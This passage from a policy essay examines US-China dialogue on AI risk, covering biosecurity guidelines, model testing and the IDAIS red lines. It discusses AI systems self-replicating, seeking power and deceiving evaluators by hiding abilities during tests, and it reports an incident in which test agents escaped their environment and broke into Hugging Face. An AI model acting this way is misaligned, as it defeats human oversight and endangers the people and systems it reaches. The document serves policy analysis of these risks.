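Secrecy is a more serious weakness for anyone trying to judge results. Without transcripts, outsiders depend on participants and funders, who have reasons to describe the meetings as a success. The dialogue could disclose more and still protect confidentiality. A Track II dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing in October 2025 was also off the record, yet the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists its joint recommendations and delegates.

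Meetings can also leak secrets. The former official who went to Thailand assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans, and didn't mind, because the Americans wanted their message to reach Beijing. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, worry that sharing technical knowledge could help a rival build better AI. Explaining how to train a model on people's judgments of its answers, for example, could do this because the method makes the model more useful as well as safer. They recommend less risky subjects, such as company safety procedures, national regulation and how an accident might happen. They also note that American policymakers complain of having to make concessions to China just to get a dialogue.

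Finally, a government can ignore whatever the experts agree on. Edelman sees this as an advantage, because officials seldom have time for "100-hour dialogues" or "50-page studies" and can pick up an idea or deny any connection with it. Deniability does make experiments easier, but it also means that seven years of meetings can end without an official decision. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan, another Brookings scholar, thinks an official dialogue matters because it brings a "green light from the top in China", which unofficial talks lack.

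These objections weaken the claims about the talks' influence more than they weaken the case for holding talks. Meetings of 40 people are a small expense compared with the harm a misunderstanding between two nuclear powers could do, so they are worth holding as long as nobody treats the experts' agreement as a promise by their governments.

### Other dialogues and advice for organisers

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, has counted 12 unofficial dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since the official talks of 2024. They vary a lot. CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation group, held four dialogues with European experts in 2024 and 2025, according to CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026). The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists. GCSP's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026) summarises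 a one-day meeting in Vienna on possible cooperation between the two countries on AI and nuclear power.

Guest and colleagues studied comparable events and the literature on Track II to work out how organisers should run dialogues on AI safety. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue already followed much of their advice by meeting on neutral ground, making time for personal contact, keeping some names private and writing glossaries. Guest and colleagues also suggest publishing a short summary after each meeting, so that developers in both countries know that experts on the other side take the dangers seriously. But Brookings and CISS waited more than four years before publishing their first reports on the dialogue.

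The dialogue departed from two of Guest and colleagues' recommendations. They favour inviting people from other countries, which makes a meeting look less like a contest between two rivals, and they suggest avoiding military uses of AI, because people tend to think about national security in terms of winners and losers. Brookings and CISS kept to two countries and made military AI their main subject. Their dialogue still survived, and the experts may have agreed on nuclear weapons partly because they were willing to discuss the subject. But Guest and colleagues had in mind a meeting mostly for technical people worried about AI that escapes human control, and engineers from competing companies might find military questions more divisive than retired colonels do.

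## Preventing biological misuse of AI

In 2021, while their governments argued over the origins of COVID-19, Chinese and American experts wrote a code of conduct for biologists. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines do not mention AI, but they concern one of the catastrophes people fear from it. Both governments supported the guidelines at first, but by August 2026 the United States wanted to delete them from the draft report of a treaty meeting, even though their text had not changed. China's official warnings about biological misuse of AI have also been inconsistent. One appeared in a technical document in 2024, was left out of the draft standard that followed, and has since reappeared elsewhere.

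### How scientists rewrote a Chinese proposal

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has 189 member states but no inspectors, so its members have looked for other ways to discourage misuse, including codes of conduct for scientists. According to Tianjin University, China first proposed a model code in 2015. Scholars at the university's biosafety centre drafted a text, which China and Pakistan submitted to the convention's review conference in 2016.

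In early 2021 the Tianjin centre reworked the text with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in Baltimore and the InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of science academies. According to the partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*, they kept in close contact with both the US State Department and the Chinese Foreign Ministry. About 20 experts from different countries reviewed drafts at two online workshops. On 26 May, the day of the second workshop, President Biden publicly told American intelligence agencies to redouble their efforts to find out whether the Covid-19 virus had come from an animal or a laboratory accident.

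Zhang (2021) sent the UN the full text of the ten short Tianjin guidelines in *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*. Under these, scientists should consider possible misuse at every stage of their research, journals should weigh the benefits of publishing a finding against the harm it could do, and institutions should set up oversight and train their staff. The guidelines carry no penalties, and governments and laboratories may adopt whichever elements suit them. China and Pakistan's *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2021) encouraged everyone to adapt the text to their own situation.

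This resembles norm localization, except that here foreigners adapted a Chinese idea. The redrafting also helped American supporters avoid looking like agents of a foreign power, since they could present the guidelines as the work of the world's science academies. But the text was easy to accept partly because it required so little that even a government with a secret weapons programme could have supported it.

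### From "endorse" to "take note"

China introduced the guidelines to the convention's members in Geneva in September 2021. China and Pakistan wanted the next review conference to endorse the guidelines and have members report on how they spread. Brazil co-sponsored the request when China and Pakistan (2022) repeated it. In November 2022, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security sent a delegation to Geneva to argue for endorsement, which the US government also supported.

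The review conference worked by consensus, so a single objection could remove almost anything. In CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), Richard Guthrie, who has long reported on the convention's meetings, lists the endorsement of the guidelines among several widely supported items that negotiators cut to get an agreement. He does not name the objector. CBW Events' daily reports show that, in the last days, Iran rejected most of the plans for future work and Russia refused to accept the review of the treaty itself. The endorsement may simply have been cut along with a lot of other text. CGTN (2022) reported that China's Foreign Ministry still claimed "wide support" for the guidelines.

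The guidelines came up again in the working group that the conference had set up to strengthen the convention, where delegates argued over whether member states should "welcome" them. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), from October, used that word and described the guidelines as one of several useful voluntary models. In December, the United States said it could not agree to a paragraph that endorsed these guidelines and mentioned no others, according to CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025).

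By August 2026 the verb had weakened to "acknowledge". CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Iran asked for "take note", China refused to accept anything weaker than "acknowledge", and the United States proposed deleting the sentence. The group's final session begins on 7 December 2026.

Negotiators could easily have met the first American objection by adding a second code to the paragraph. The content of the guidelines does less to explain the deletion. Guthrie treats the American reversal as an example of national politics changing a country's position. It is not unusual for countries at the convention to put their own side first, and plausibly, the Trump administration did not want a treaty document to honour a code named after a Chinese city. If so, distrust of China as a rival, rather than of the code itself, blocked recognition for a voluntary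 text that laboratories can use anyway.

It is less clear how many laboratories use the guidelines. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) that the World Health Organization has included them in its guidance on the life sciences. A university or research funder that changed its procedures because of the guidelines would be better evidence of use.

### Extra help or forbidden content

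The working group's chair opened the August session by citing recent reports that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature. American and Chinese officials had begun to worry about AI and biology some years earlier, but described the danger differently.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, the conference version of the 44-document comparison, found quite strong overlap on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The American documents mentioned the subject more often. Biden's 2023 executive order was concerned with how much AI *adds* to what an attacker could already do with the internet, a quantity that specialists call "uplift":

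uplift = chance of success with AI and the internet − chance of success with the internet alone

The order also required officials to consider how AI could help defend against such weapons. Trump revoked it, but his 2025 Action Plan still called for the government's AI testing centre to evaluate the most powerful models for national security risks such as these weapons.

Chinese evaluators started from a list of things a model must not say. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked research institute, tested models on more than 20 items, including hazardous chemicals. It classed hazardous chemicals under "content security", as a violation of laws and regulations, alongside gambling and pornography. This classification was natural in a country whose internet regulator had spent years policing content. The institute later renamed the category "bottom lines/red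 lines".

The two approaches lead to different tests, and a model could pass one while failing the other.

| | Content test | Uplift test |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester asks | Does the model give a forbidden answer? | Do people get further with the model than without it? |
| What the tester measures | The share of dangerous questions that the model refuses | The difference between a group with the model and a group without it |
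| Main weakness | Misses help that looks harmless one answer at a time, and penalises facts found in any textbook | Is slow and expensive, and a worrying result may be dangerous to publish |

A Chinese company could therefore report truthfully that its model refuses 98% of dangerous questions, and an American official would still not know whether the model helps attackers. The content test is useful, though, because it is easy enough to repeat for every new version of a model, and because a model that answers openly dangerous questions has a problem however much or little it helps attackers.

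### The warning that came and went

In February 2024 a Chinese standards committee, TC260, issued a technical document called *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Most of it covered familiar subjects such as content and training data, but it also advised companies to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that deceives people or copies itself, and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for biological or chemical weapons. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, notes that there were no concrete tests for any of these risks.

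The committee then began to turn the document into a national standard, which would carry more authority. The first draft, in May 2024, left out the long-term risks.

The February passage had only asked companies to pay attention, so dropping it did not repeal a rule. The committee may have dropped it because a standard needs testable requirements, and China had no agreed test for biological misuse. It may also have thought the danger remote, or not wanted to burden companies with it. Still, the omission suggests that the warning had no powerful defender on the committee at the time.

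In September 2024, the same committee listed misuse for biological weapons in its first AI Safety Governance Framework, a broader, voluntary document that Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* summarises. Early the next year, Chinese plans for technical standards also began to cover the most serious AI risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

Version 2.0 of the framework followed in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called it a significant evolution, because it covered misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and introduced a way of grading risks by severity. The committee also kept its strong focus on "information content risks".

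The central government has been less consistent than the committee. One of its white papers linked AI to dangerous chemicals but did not mention AI in its section on biology. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* suggests a harmless explanation, that Beijing wanted to draw attention to its leadership of an international workshop on AI and chemical safety. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged the risks of combining AI with biology, and that the standards committee had produced version 3.0 of the framework. The regulator's concern matters more than the committee's because regulators can make companies act.

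### What companies and governments do

In mid-2024 Chinese companies still lagged behind American ones in testing for dangerous capabilities. Tencent had described the American tests in a white paper. Baichuan, another Chinese developer, published tests of its models' abilities and behaviour, but none for dangerous capabilities.

The gap has since narrowed. Concordia AI has found that Chinese researchers who evaluate models now pay more attention to chemical and biological misuse. They used to concentrate on toxic language and bias. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, mentioned earlier, are part of this change. In August 2026, Concordia AI also reported that risk scores on its own monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

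Companies can also restrict what a model will discuss. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that block sensitive questions about biology, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. These restrictions work while the company runs the model on its own computers.

Screening DNA orders can stop an attacker at a later stage. Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order, so a supplier that checks the sequence and the customer could catch a dangerous order whichever AI model the customer had used. The 2025 Action Plan proposed requiring institutions that receive federal research money to buy from suppliers that make both checks, with enforcement instead of voluntary promises.

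China has several binding laws on biological risks. In 2001 it made the illegal manufacture, trade, storage or release of disease pathogens a crime against public security, and its biosecurity law took effect in 2021. It also controls exports of sensitive biological materials and equipment. But the Foreign Ministry's account of these laws mentions no duty to screen DNA orders. Strict American screening would do little to stop a buyer who could order the same DNA from a foreign supplier that doesn't screen orders.

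The most detailed joint proposals come from a Track II dialogue run by CNAS and INHR, a non-profit organisation. In *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, experts who had met in Thailand, Geneva, Shanghai and elsewhere made 20 proposals. Fifteen organisations endorsed the recommendations, including the Tianjin and Johns Hopkins centres that had written the 2021 guidelines, which the experts cited as a precedent.

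They wanted governments to:

- require regular safety tests of the most capable AI models, both general ones and those trained mainly on biological data;
- screen DNA orders and customers, and cover the desktop machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA;
- name an official contact point for AI and biology, and share information about threats;
- avoid checking a dangerous AI design by making it in a laboratory, and use safe substitutes instead.

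They also defined "biosafety" as preventing accidents and "biosecurity" as preventing theft and misuse. Chinese normally uses one term, 生物安全, for both. Without separate definitions, two delegations could agree to cooperate on 生物安全 when one meant preventing laboratory accidents and the other meant preventing terrorism.

All this makes the field better prepared than most for official talks. Xiao called biological misuse a logical starting point for such talks, but then made practical suggestions on cyberattacks, fake videos and fraud, and none specific to biology. The Track II list would supply those.

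### Localization, imitation or shared interest?

The February 2024 warning looks like imitation. It covered much the same dangers as American AI companies' safety policies, included no tests, and was removed by May. Its removal would have disappointed an outsider who had judged China's intentions by the February document.

The later frameworks look more like localization. Respected Chinese bodies wrote them for Chinese companies. They added the danger of weapons to an existing system for controlling content, kept that system's political priorities and included their own method of grading risks. Institutions have not yet changed their habits, which is the last of Acharya's stages. Companies may still ignore the frameworks, whereas that stage would involve, for example, a regulator holding back a model because it failed a biology test.

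Shared interest probably explains why the idea survived. More than two decades before the February document, China had made it a crime to handle pathogens illegally, so it hardly needed American AI companies to persuade it that engineered diseases were dangerous. American practice supplied only a way of thinking about what AI adds to the danger and some methods of measuring it. Neither country had to believe the other's ethics codes for this to happen, because Tencent's staff could learn from American tests by reading about them.

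### Accusations that nobody can check

The two governments also accuse each other of serious wrongdoing in biology. When China presented the Tianjin Guidelines in 2021, the South China Morning Post reported the event in the context of China's tensions with Washington over the origins of COVID-19. American arms control reports have raised concerns about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutes, and Chinese officials have demanded more openness about American military laboratories. Russia wants the convention's members to declare military laboratories they run abroad. Few other countries supported its 2022 allegations about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine.

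The convention cannot settle such disputes because it has no formal verification system. Negotiations to create one collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the result. On this issue, the two countries nearly swap the positions they take on AI. China's Foreign Ministry calls a verification mechanism the most effective way to ensure compliance and "build mutual trust", while the American delegation in August 2026 questioned wording about legally binding measures. This counts against Xiao's generalisation that Chinese diplomacy treats trust as a condition for cooperating. However, Beijing may find verification easy to recommend as long as it can count on Washington to object.

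These accusations are less damaging to a rule about AI if it targets terrorists and other non-state actors, as Treasury Secretary Bessent has proposed, because both governments fear such actors. Experts cooperated on the Tianjin Guidelines during the worst period of the COVID-19 dispute. Suspicion becomes a bigger obstacle when cooperation means telling the other government what a model can do.

### Test results that are dangerous to share

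A full report of a biological test would show which tasks a model helps with, and perhaps how the testers got past its safeguards. Terrorists or a government with a weapons programme could use that information. A rival could also learn how advanced the model was. The Tianjin Guidelines already include a principle that scientists should balance the benefits of publishing against the harm, and by that principle testers would be right to withhold some of their findings.

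A government with good tests and a government with none could both refuse to publish test details and give the same reason. They could instead share less sensitive facts: how many specialists took part, whether the tests measured uplift or only refusals, what result would have delayed a release, and whether one ever did. These facts would be hard to fake, though they would not prove that a model was safe. MacCarthy and Schonander want the official dialogue to compare testing methods in this way, without either side making its precautions conditional on the other's.

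### Models that anyone can download

Developers who release a model's weights let other people run and modify it without supervision. Someone could then remove the safeguards, and the developer could not see or reverse this. Almost all of China's leading models have open weights. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the United States does not restrict open models and that the Trump administration encourages them for their "geostrategic value". In June 2026, Washington used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, whose weights were not public, but anyone could still download open models.

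The open release of models changes the game of restraint described earlier. A safeguard against biological misuse that takes little money or effort is still worthwhile whatever the rival does. But limits on open models protect people much better if both countries adopt them, because an attacker needs only one capable model without safeguards, from either country.

Suppose that limits in both countries would be worth 10 to each government, that limits in only one would be worth 2 to each, and that a government pays 5 in lost influence and business if it imposes them. The numbers are invented, but they show the difficulty. If neither government acts, each gets 0. One that acts alone gets 2 − 5 = −3. If both act, each gets 5, compared with 2 for a government that leaves the work to its rival. Using the earlier formula, limits pay only if the rival is at least 50% likely to adopt them too:

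p ≥ 3 / (3 + 3) = 1/2

If the cost fell from 5 to 1, a government acting alone would gain 1, which is better than nothing, so each would act regardless of what the other did.

Trust therefore matters more for open models than for other efforts to prevent biological misuse, and there is little of it. MacCarthy and Schonander expect that Beijing would see American pressure on Chinese open models as a hidden attempt to hold back its AI industry. Applying the same limits to American models would probably do more to ease that suspicion than a better ethics code.

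As a cheaper first step, the Track II experts asked governments to consider limiting open access to the weights of certain models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. Few people use these specialised models, so the commercial loss would probably be small. The limits would not cover general-purpose chatbots, which both governments want the rest of the world to adopt but which may also help an attacker.

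## Preventing loss of control over AI

Governments feared engineered diseases long before AI could help make them. Loss of control over AI is a newer fear, and officials in both countries have had trouble taking it seriously. According to the American side, Chinese delegates called it academic in Geneva in May 2024, but in July 2026 Xi Jinping said publicly that countries must prevent it. For most of the time between, a group of scientists had been pressing the idea on Chinese officials. The way it entered Chinese policy may be the closest parallel in AI to the process Acharya described. The American government dropped the language of safety in 2025 and returned to it in 2026, when American companies' models began to alarm officials.

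### Five red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) first met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 31 October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University convened the meeting with Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Their joint statement asked in general terms for coordinated action on research and governance. Russell was blunter, saying that if developers can't demonstrate that their approach is safe, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop" (CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*).

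Most participants are academics, but IDAIS's published lists of signatories also include people with influence in companies and the Chinese state. The head of research at ByteDance and the chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) signed in Beijing in 2024. A researcher from Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, has signed three times. Two staff members from the state-linked China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which tests Chinese models, signed in Shanghai.

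The Beijing meeting, in March 2024, produced the group's best-known text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It sets five limits:

- Self-replication: an AI system should need a person's express permission and help before it can copy or improve itself. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as copying.
- Power-seeking: no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
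- Weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattack: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, an attack that causes serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross the other lines.

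Several of these limits concern what a system *can* do, so a developer could cross one before anything goes wrong. A laboratory can therefore test for these abilities without waiting for an accident. The limit on power-seeking is much harder to apply because nobody has said how much influence is "undue".

Deception matters most to anyone who has to rely on test results. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten has a dangerous ability, and that a test finds it 90% of the time with no false alarms. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models hide the ability during tests, the chance rises to nearly 6%. If all of them hide it, the chance is 10%, the same as before the test. A government that tests for the other four dangers but ignores deception could therefore be reassured by results that are no evidence of safety.

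The scientists also proposed how governments should enforce the limits. Each country would register AI models and training runs above a certain size or ability, and developers would have to prove that their systems stayed within the limits. A country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. Companies and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. IDAIS reports that Chinese officials who heard the proposal the next day "expressed enthusiasm", but neither Washington nor Beijing has accepted anything close to it.

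Later meetings built on the list. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists called AI safety a "global public good" and asked developers to show their own national authorities that their systems would not cross lines such as those from Beijing (Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*). They also wanted research into how to verify companies' and states' safety claims. The July 2025 meeting in Shanghai focused on deception. Earlier statements had mostly described future dangers, but the participants in Shanghai declared that some existing systems showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

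The scientists' emphasis changed at their fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories warned mainly about cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors, and mentioned loss of control among the challenges ahead. This brought them closer to what Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted to discuss with Beijing, but it also made loss of control a lower priority while the evidence for it was growing.

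### From the scientists to Chinese standards

Six months after the Beijing meeting, the Chinese standards committee TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). The framework includes the risk that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". This passage clearly resembles the red lines but leaves out deception.

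A Chinese research institute filled the gap the following year. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had just helped to host the IDAIS meeting on deception, released its own framework for developers in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists what the laboratory covers. (Concordia AI co-wrote that framework, so it is hardly a neutral judge of its merits.)

| Red line, March 2024 | TC260 framework, September 2024 | Shanghai AI Laboratory framework, July 2025 |
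|---|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself | Self-replication, but not self-improvement | Self-replication, and AI research that AI carries out without control |
| Seeking power | Seeking outside power and trying to take control | No separate category |
| Helping to make weapons | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and missiles | Biological and chemical risks |
| Autonomous cyberattack | Use of AI to launch or speed up attacks | Cyber offence |
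| Deceiving designers or regulators | Missing | Strategic deception and scheming |

IDAIS deserves only part of the credit for this. TC260's February 2024 document, which warned of AI that deceives people or copies itself, came out a month before the Beijing meeting. China promised in 2021 to keep AI always under human control. Yi Zeng, who signed the first three IDAIS statements, had already led the drafting of the 2019 Beijing Principles, which called for research on superintelligence. Chinese experts were helping to develop the international idea while bringing it to China, so "foreign norm" describes it only loosely.

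TC260 probably borrowed one detail from the scientists. It recommended registering AI systems whose computing power and reasoning ability passed a certain threshold, which is close to what they had asked for in March. Chinese companies already had to file their algorithms with the internet regulator, so the proposal extended a familiar procedure. TC260 left out the international audit and the threat to market access, which would have let foreigners check compliance. Acharya calls this kind of selective borrowing "grafting and pruning".

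The framework also adds loss of control to a much broader notion of 安全 (*anquan*), which covers both safety and security. It counts export restrictions on chips as a safety risk, blaming "certain countries" for "unilateral coercive measures". It also covers threats to "ideological security" and the use of AI in "cognitive warfare". The passage on runaway AI comes last in a group of "ethical risks", after one about changing attitudes to employment and fertility. The remedies for that group, filtering out discrimination and giving AI in key sectors good emergency controls, would do little about a system that was copying itself.

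In Version 2.0, from September 2025, the drafters took the danger more seriously. They now described AI making sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence, and added a principle against uncontrolled risks that "could threaten the survival and development of humanity" (both quoted in CISS's report on the term). Their new remedies were for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages and for developers to install "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). They also introduced five grades of risk, the highest of them "extremely serious" (SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). Ten days later, the committee invited organisations to help turn the grading into a formal standard.

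Sheehan and Singer think the second version was written mainly for Chinese readers. TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than waiting a few days for the UN General Assembly, and the first version had already led to Chinese technical standards. If they are right, the second version is better evidence of what Chinese regulators fear than a diplomatic text would be, though compliance with it is still voluntary.

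Other Chinese writers have described the danger in the Communist Party's vocabulary. Weng (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From Second-Order Control to Fourth-Order Avoidance"), starts from "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), the party's term for preparing for the worst case. Weng, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, imagines an AI "Chernobyl accident" and argues for safety thresholds and backup systems to prevent one. In January 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology wrote that industry could grow sustainably only with a "safety core" inside the "development flywheel". An official can support safety on those terms without appearing to draw on American warnings about superintelligence.

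### The people who carried it

The scientists' links to officials are easier to trace than their influence. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to AI safety institutes abroad. The Carnegie Endowment names Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council, among the association's leading figures. All three have signed IDAIS statements and have the standing at home that Acharya's local champions need. Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computing, would be especially hard to portray as speaking for foreigners.

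The idea may also have reached the top of the party through Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. That July, he told the World AI Conference that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". It is not public whether he had told the Politburo the same thing.

Chinese leaders may have supported all this without being persuaded. The Carnegie Endowment judged that the government put economic growth first and backed the association largely because it wanted a place in international discussions. That would be what Johnston calls social influence, in which a state changes its behaviour for the sake of its standing. Social influence can still produce a working institution, but the institution might weaken if foreigners lost interest in AI safety.

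### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi addressed the World AI Conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control", according to the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The quoted phrase repeats the 2021 ethical norms almost word for word. Xi also used the term 失控, "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* of specialists' comments on the speech that she knew of no earlier time he had applied the term specifically to AI.

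Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, noted that Xi made safety his second point of four, whereas Chinese leaders used to leave it until the end of a speech or mention it in a list. Lu thinks Beijing could treat the dangers of advanced models as remote while Chinese models lagged, but can't now that they are close to the best. Lu also acknowledges that the change may be opportunistic, since a country selling AI to the world benefits from sounding responsible.

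The sentence after Xi's promise of human control is aimed at Washington. As China's State Council (2026) summarised it, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI or putting one country's security above that of others. TC260 had combined the same two subjects in 2024. An American official who wanted to welcome Xi's commitment would have to quote it selectively, as some supporters of cooperation do. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects encouraging remarks by Chinese leaders, including Xi's. It is a useful record of what they have said, but it leaves out their less encouraging remarks.

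Although Xi's speech was easy for him to give, it was more than a message to foreigners, because officials also take a top leader's words as instructions. In September, the Concordia AI briefing that described the regulator's concern about biology reported that the regulator had also flagged loss of control.

### Whose control?

The most cynical reading of Xi's phrase is that "human control" means control by the Communist Party. Sheehan and Singer come close to this reading when they describe the party's fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". Kimmel pointed out that "secure and controllable" is ambiguous, and Arcesati isn't sure that Xi shares Western researchers' worry that a system might pursue goals its makers never intended. An essay in the party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, seemed to favour an even wider meaning, that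 of preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI.

The objection is partly right, since the 2024 framework does use safety to cover censorship and trade, but it doesn't follow that the promise is false. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democrats, argues that a party determined to control everything has a strong reason to want to be able to shut down its AI systems. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's rule, so Beijing should care about the danger out of self-interest alone.

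The two meanings of control differ when someone other than the state directs the model. If a Chinese dissident runs a downloaded model at home and it writes about Tiananmen as asked, an engineer would say the model is under control, but a censor would not. Chinese officials could use fear of runaway AI to justify tighter rules on such users, and American negotiators would not want to sign a text that helped them do it.

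A joint rule could avoid the problem by covering only systems that act against the people operating them. A censor could not use a rule such as "A system must not copy itself to another computer without its operator's permission." Negotiators would have to insist on this limit because they have no settled definition of "loss of control" to rely on. CISS found no such definition in Chinese. In the US, Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI, notes that the term appears in California's law on advanced AI and in a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, but that policymakers have no shared understanding of what it concretely means.

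### Safety returns to Washington as national security

The United States acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI when it signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. After Trump returned to office, the word "safety" became unwelcome. Siddiqui and colleagues quote Vice President Vance as saying that the future of AI "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". Work on the problem continued, since the 2025 Action Plan directed the Pentagon's research agency to study ways of controlling AI. But a Chinese official listening to Vance would have had some reason to think that Washington no longer believed the warnings it had given in Geneva the year before.

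AI safety returned to US policy in 2026. Xiao observes that Trump's executive order and memorandum in June placed it "firmly within a national security framework". The Center for American Progress says the administration disliked regulation but had been "mugged by reality" and set up a secret system that amounted to licensing. The administration used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a restricted release of GPT-5.6.

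Calling AI safety a matter of national security won it powerful supporters in Washington but probably made it sound worse in Beijing. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, complains that American terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have also served as "tools of industrial policy", because access to the most advanced models depends more on political alliances than on safety records. American critics make much the same complaint about *anquan*, the Chinese word for both "safety" and "security".

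### A visit and a proposal

Three Americans went to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss loss of control with Chinese counterparts, a trip they describe in *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026). Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, a former FBI agent and White House official, presented a method adapted from intelligence work for spotting early signs of loss of control. Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explained technical safeguards, such as several layers of monitoring and using AI to help supervise AI. Mark Beall, who once directed AI strategy at the Pentagon's AI centre, drew on both Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint.

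The visitors spoke at two conferences and met privately with researchers, officials and company staff. They concluded that a basis for structured dialogue exists, but they don't report what any Chinese participant said, so readers can't check that conclusion. Beall used Confucius in a courteous attempt to make the case in local terms, but localization depends on Chinese people making the argument to one another.

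The Center for American Progress went further in September, just before the official AI talks. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had asked the US government in an open letter to support international efforts to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of AI that automates its own improvement. The think tank wanted Washington to ask Beijing whether it was open to such efforts. It proposed five results for the talks: an emergency channel, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group, a promise to publish research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents.

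One of its headings is "Mutual self-interest required, not mutual trust", which is true of some of the proposals and doubtful for others. Publishing research on control belongs in the third row of the game of restraint, where a country still benefits from acting alone. The think tank argues that America should publish such work even if China doesn't, because Chinese developers who used it would build safer models. A method for making AI obey can also make it more useful, so America might give up some advantage by publishing it, but the reasoning is sound.

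Slowing down is different because a country that paused alone could lose its lead. That puts the decision in the top row, where a government needs a good deal of confidence in its rival. Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is about as direct an example of distrust blocking cooperation as any American official has given. But Bessent doubted what China would do, and a more sincere Chinese ethics code would hardly have settled that doubt, though a way to check whether Chinese laboratories had paused might have.

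China's state broadcaster, CCTV, had published two conditions. It said that both sides should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and that the Americans should first prove that their rules applied equally to their own companies, with public criteria and outside audits. The Center for American Progress replied that Washington had mostly met the second condition, since it was restricting American models and had exempted open Chinese ones. But the licensing rules were secret, so when Anthropic's models became unavailable for a few weeks, Beijing could not know which rule was responsible or whether it would apply next time.

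### An American accident as a Chinese argument

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xiao used the incident to argue for regular contact between the two governments, pointing out that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai had helped to contain the agents. To Xiao, the incident showed how capable such agents had become and how useful foreign help could be when they failed. The example also made China's open models look good at a time when some American officials wanted to restrict them.

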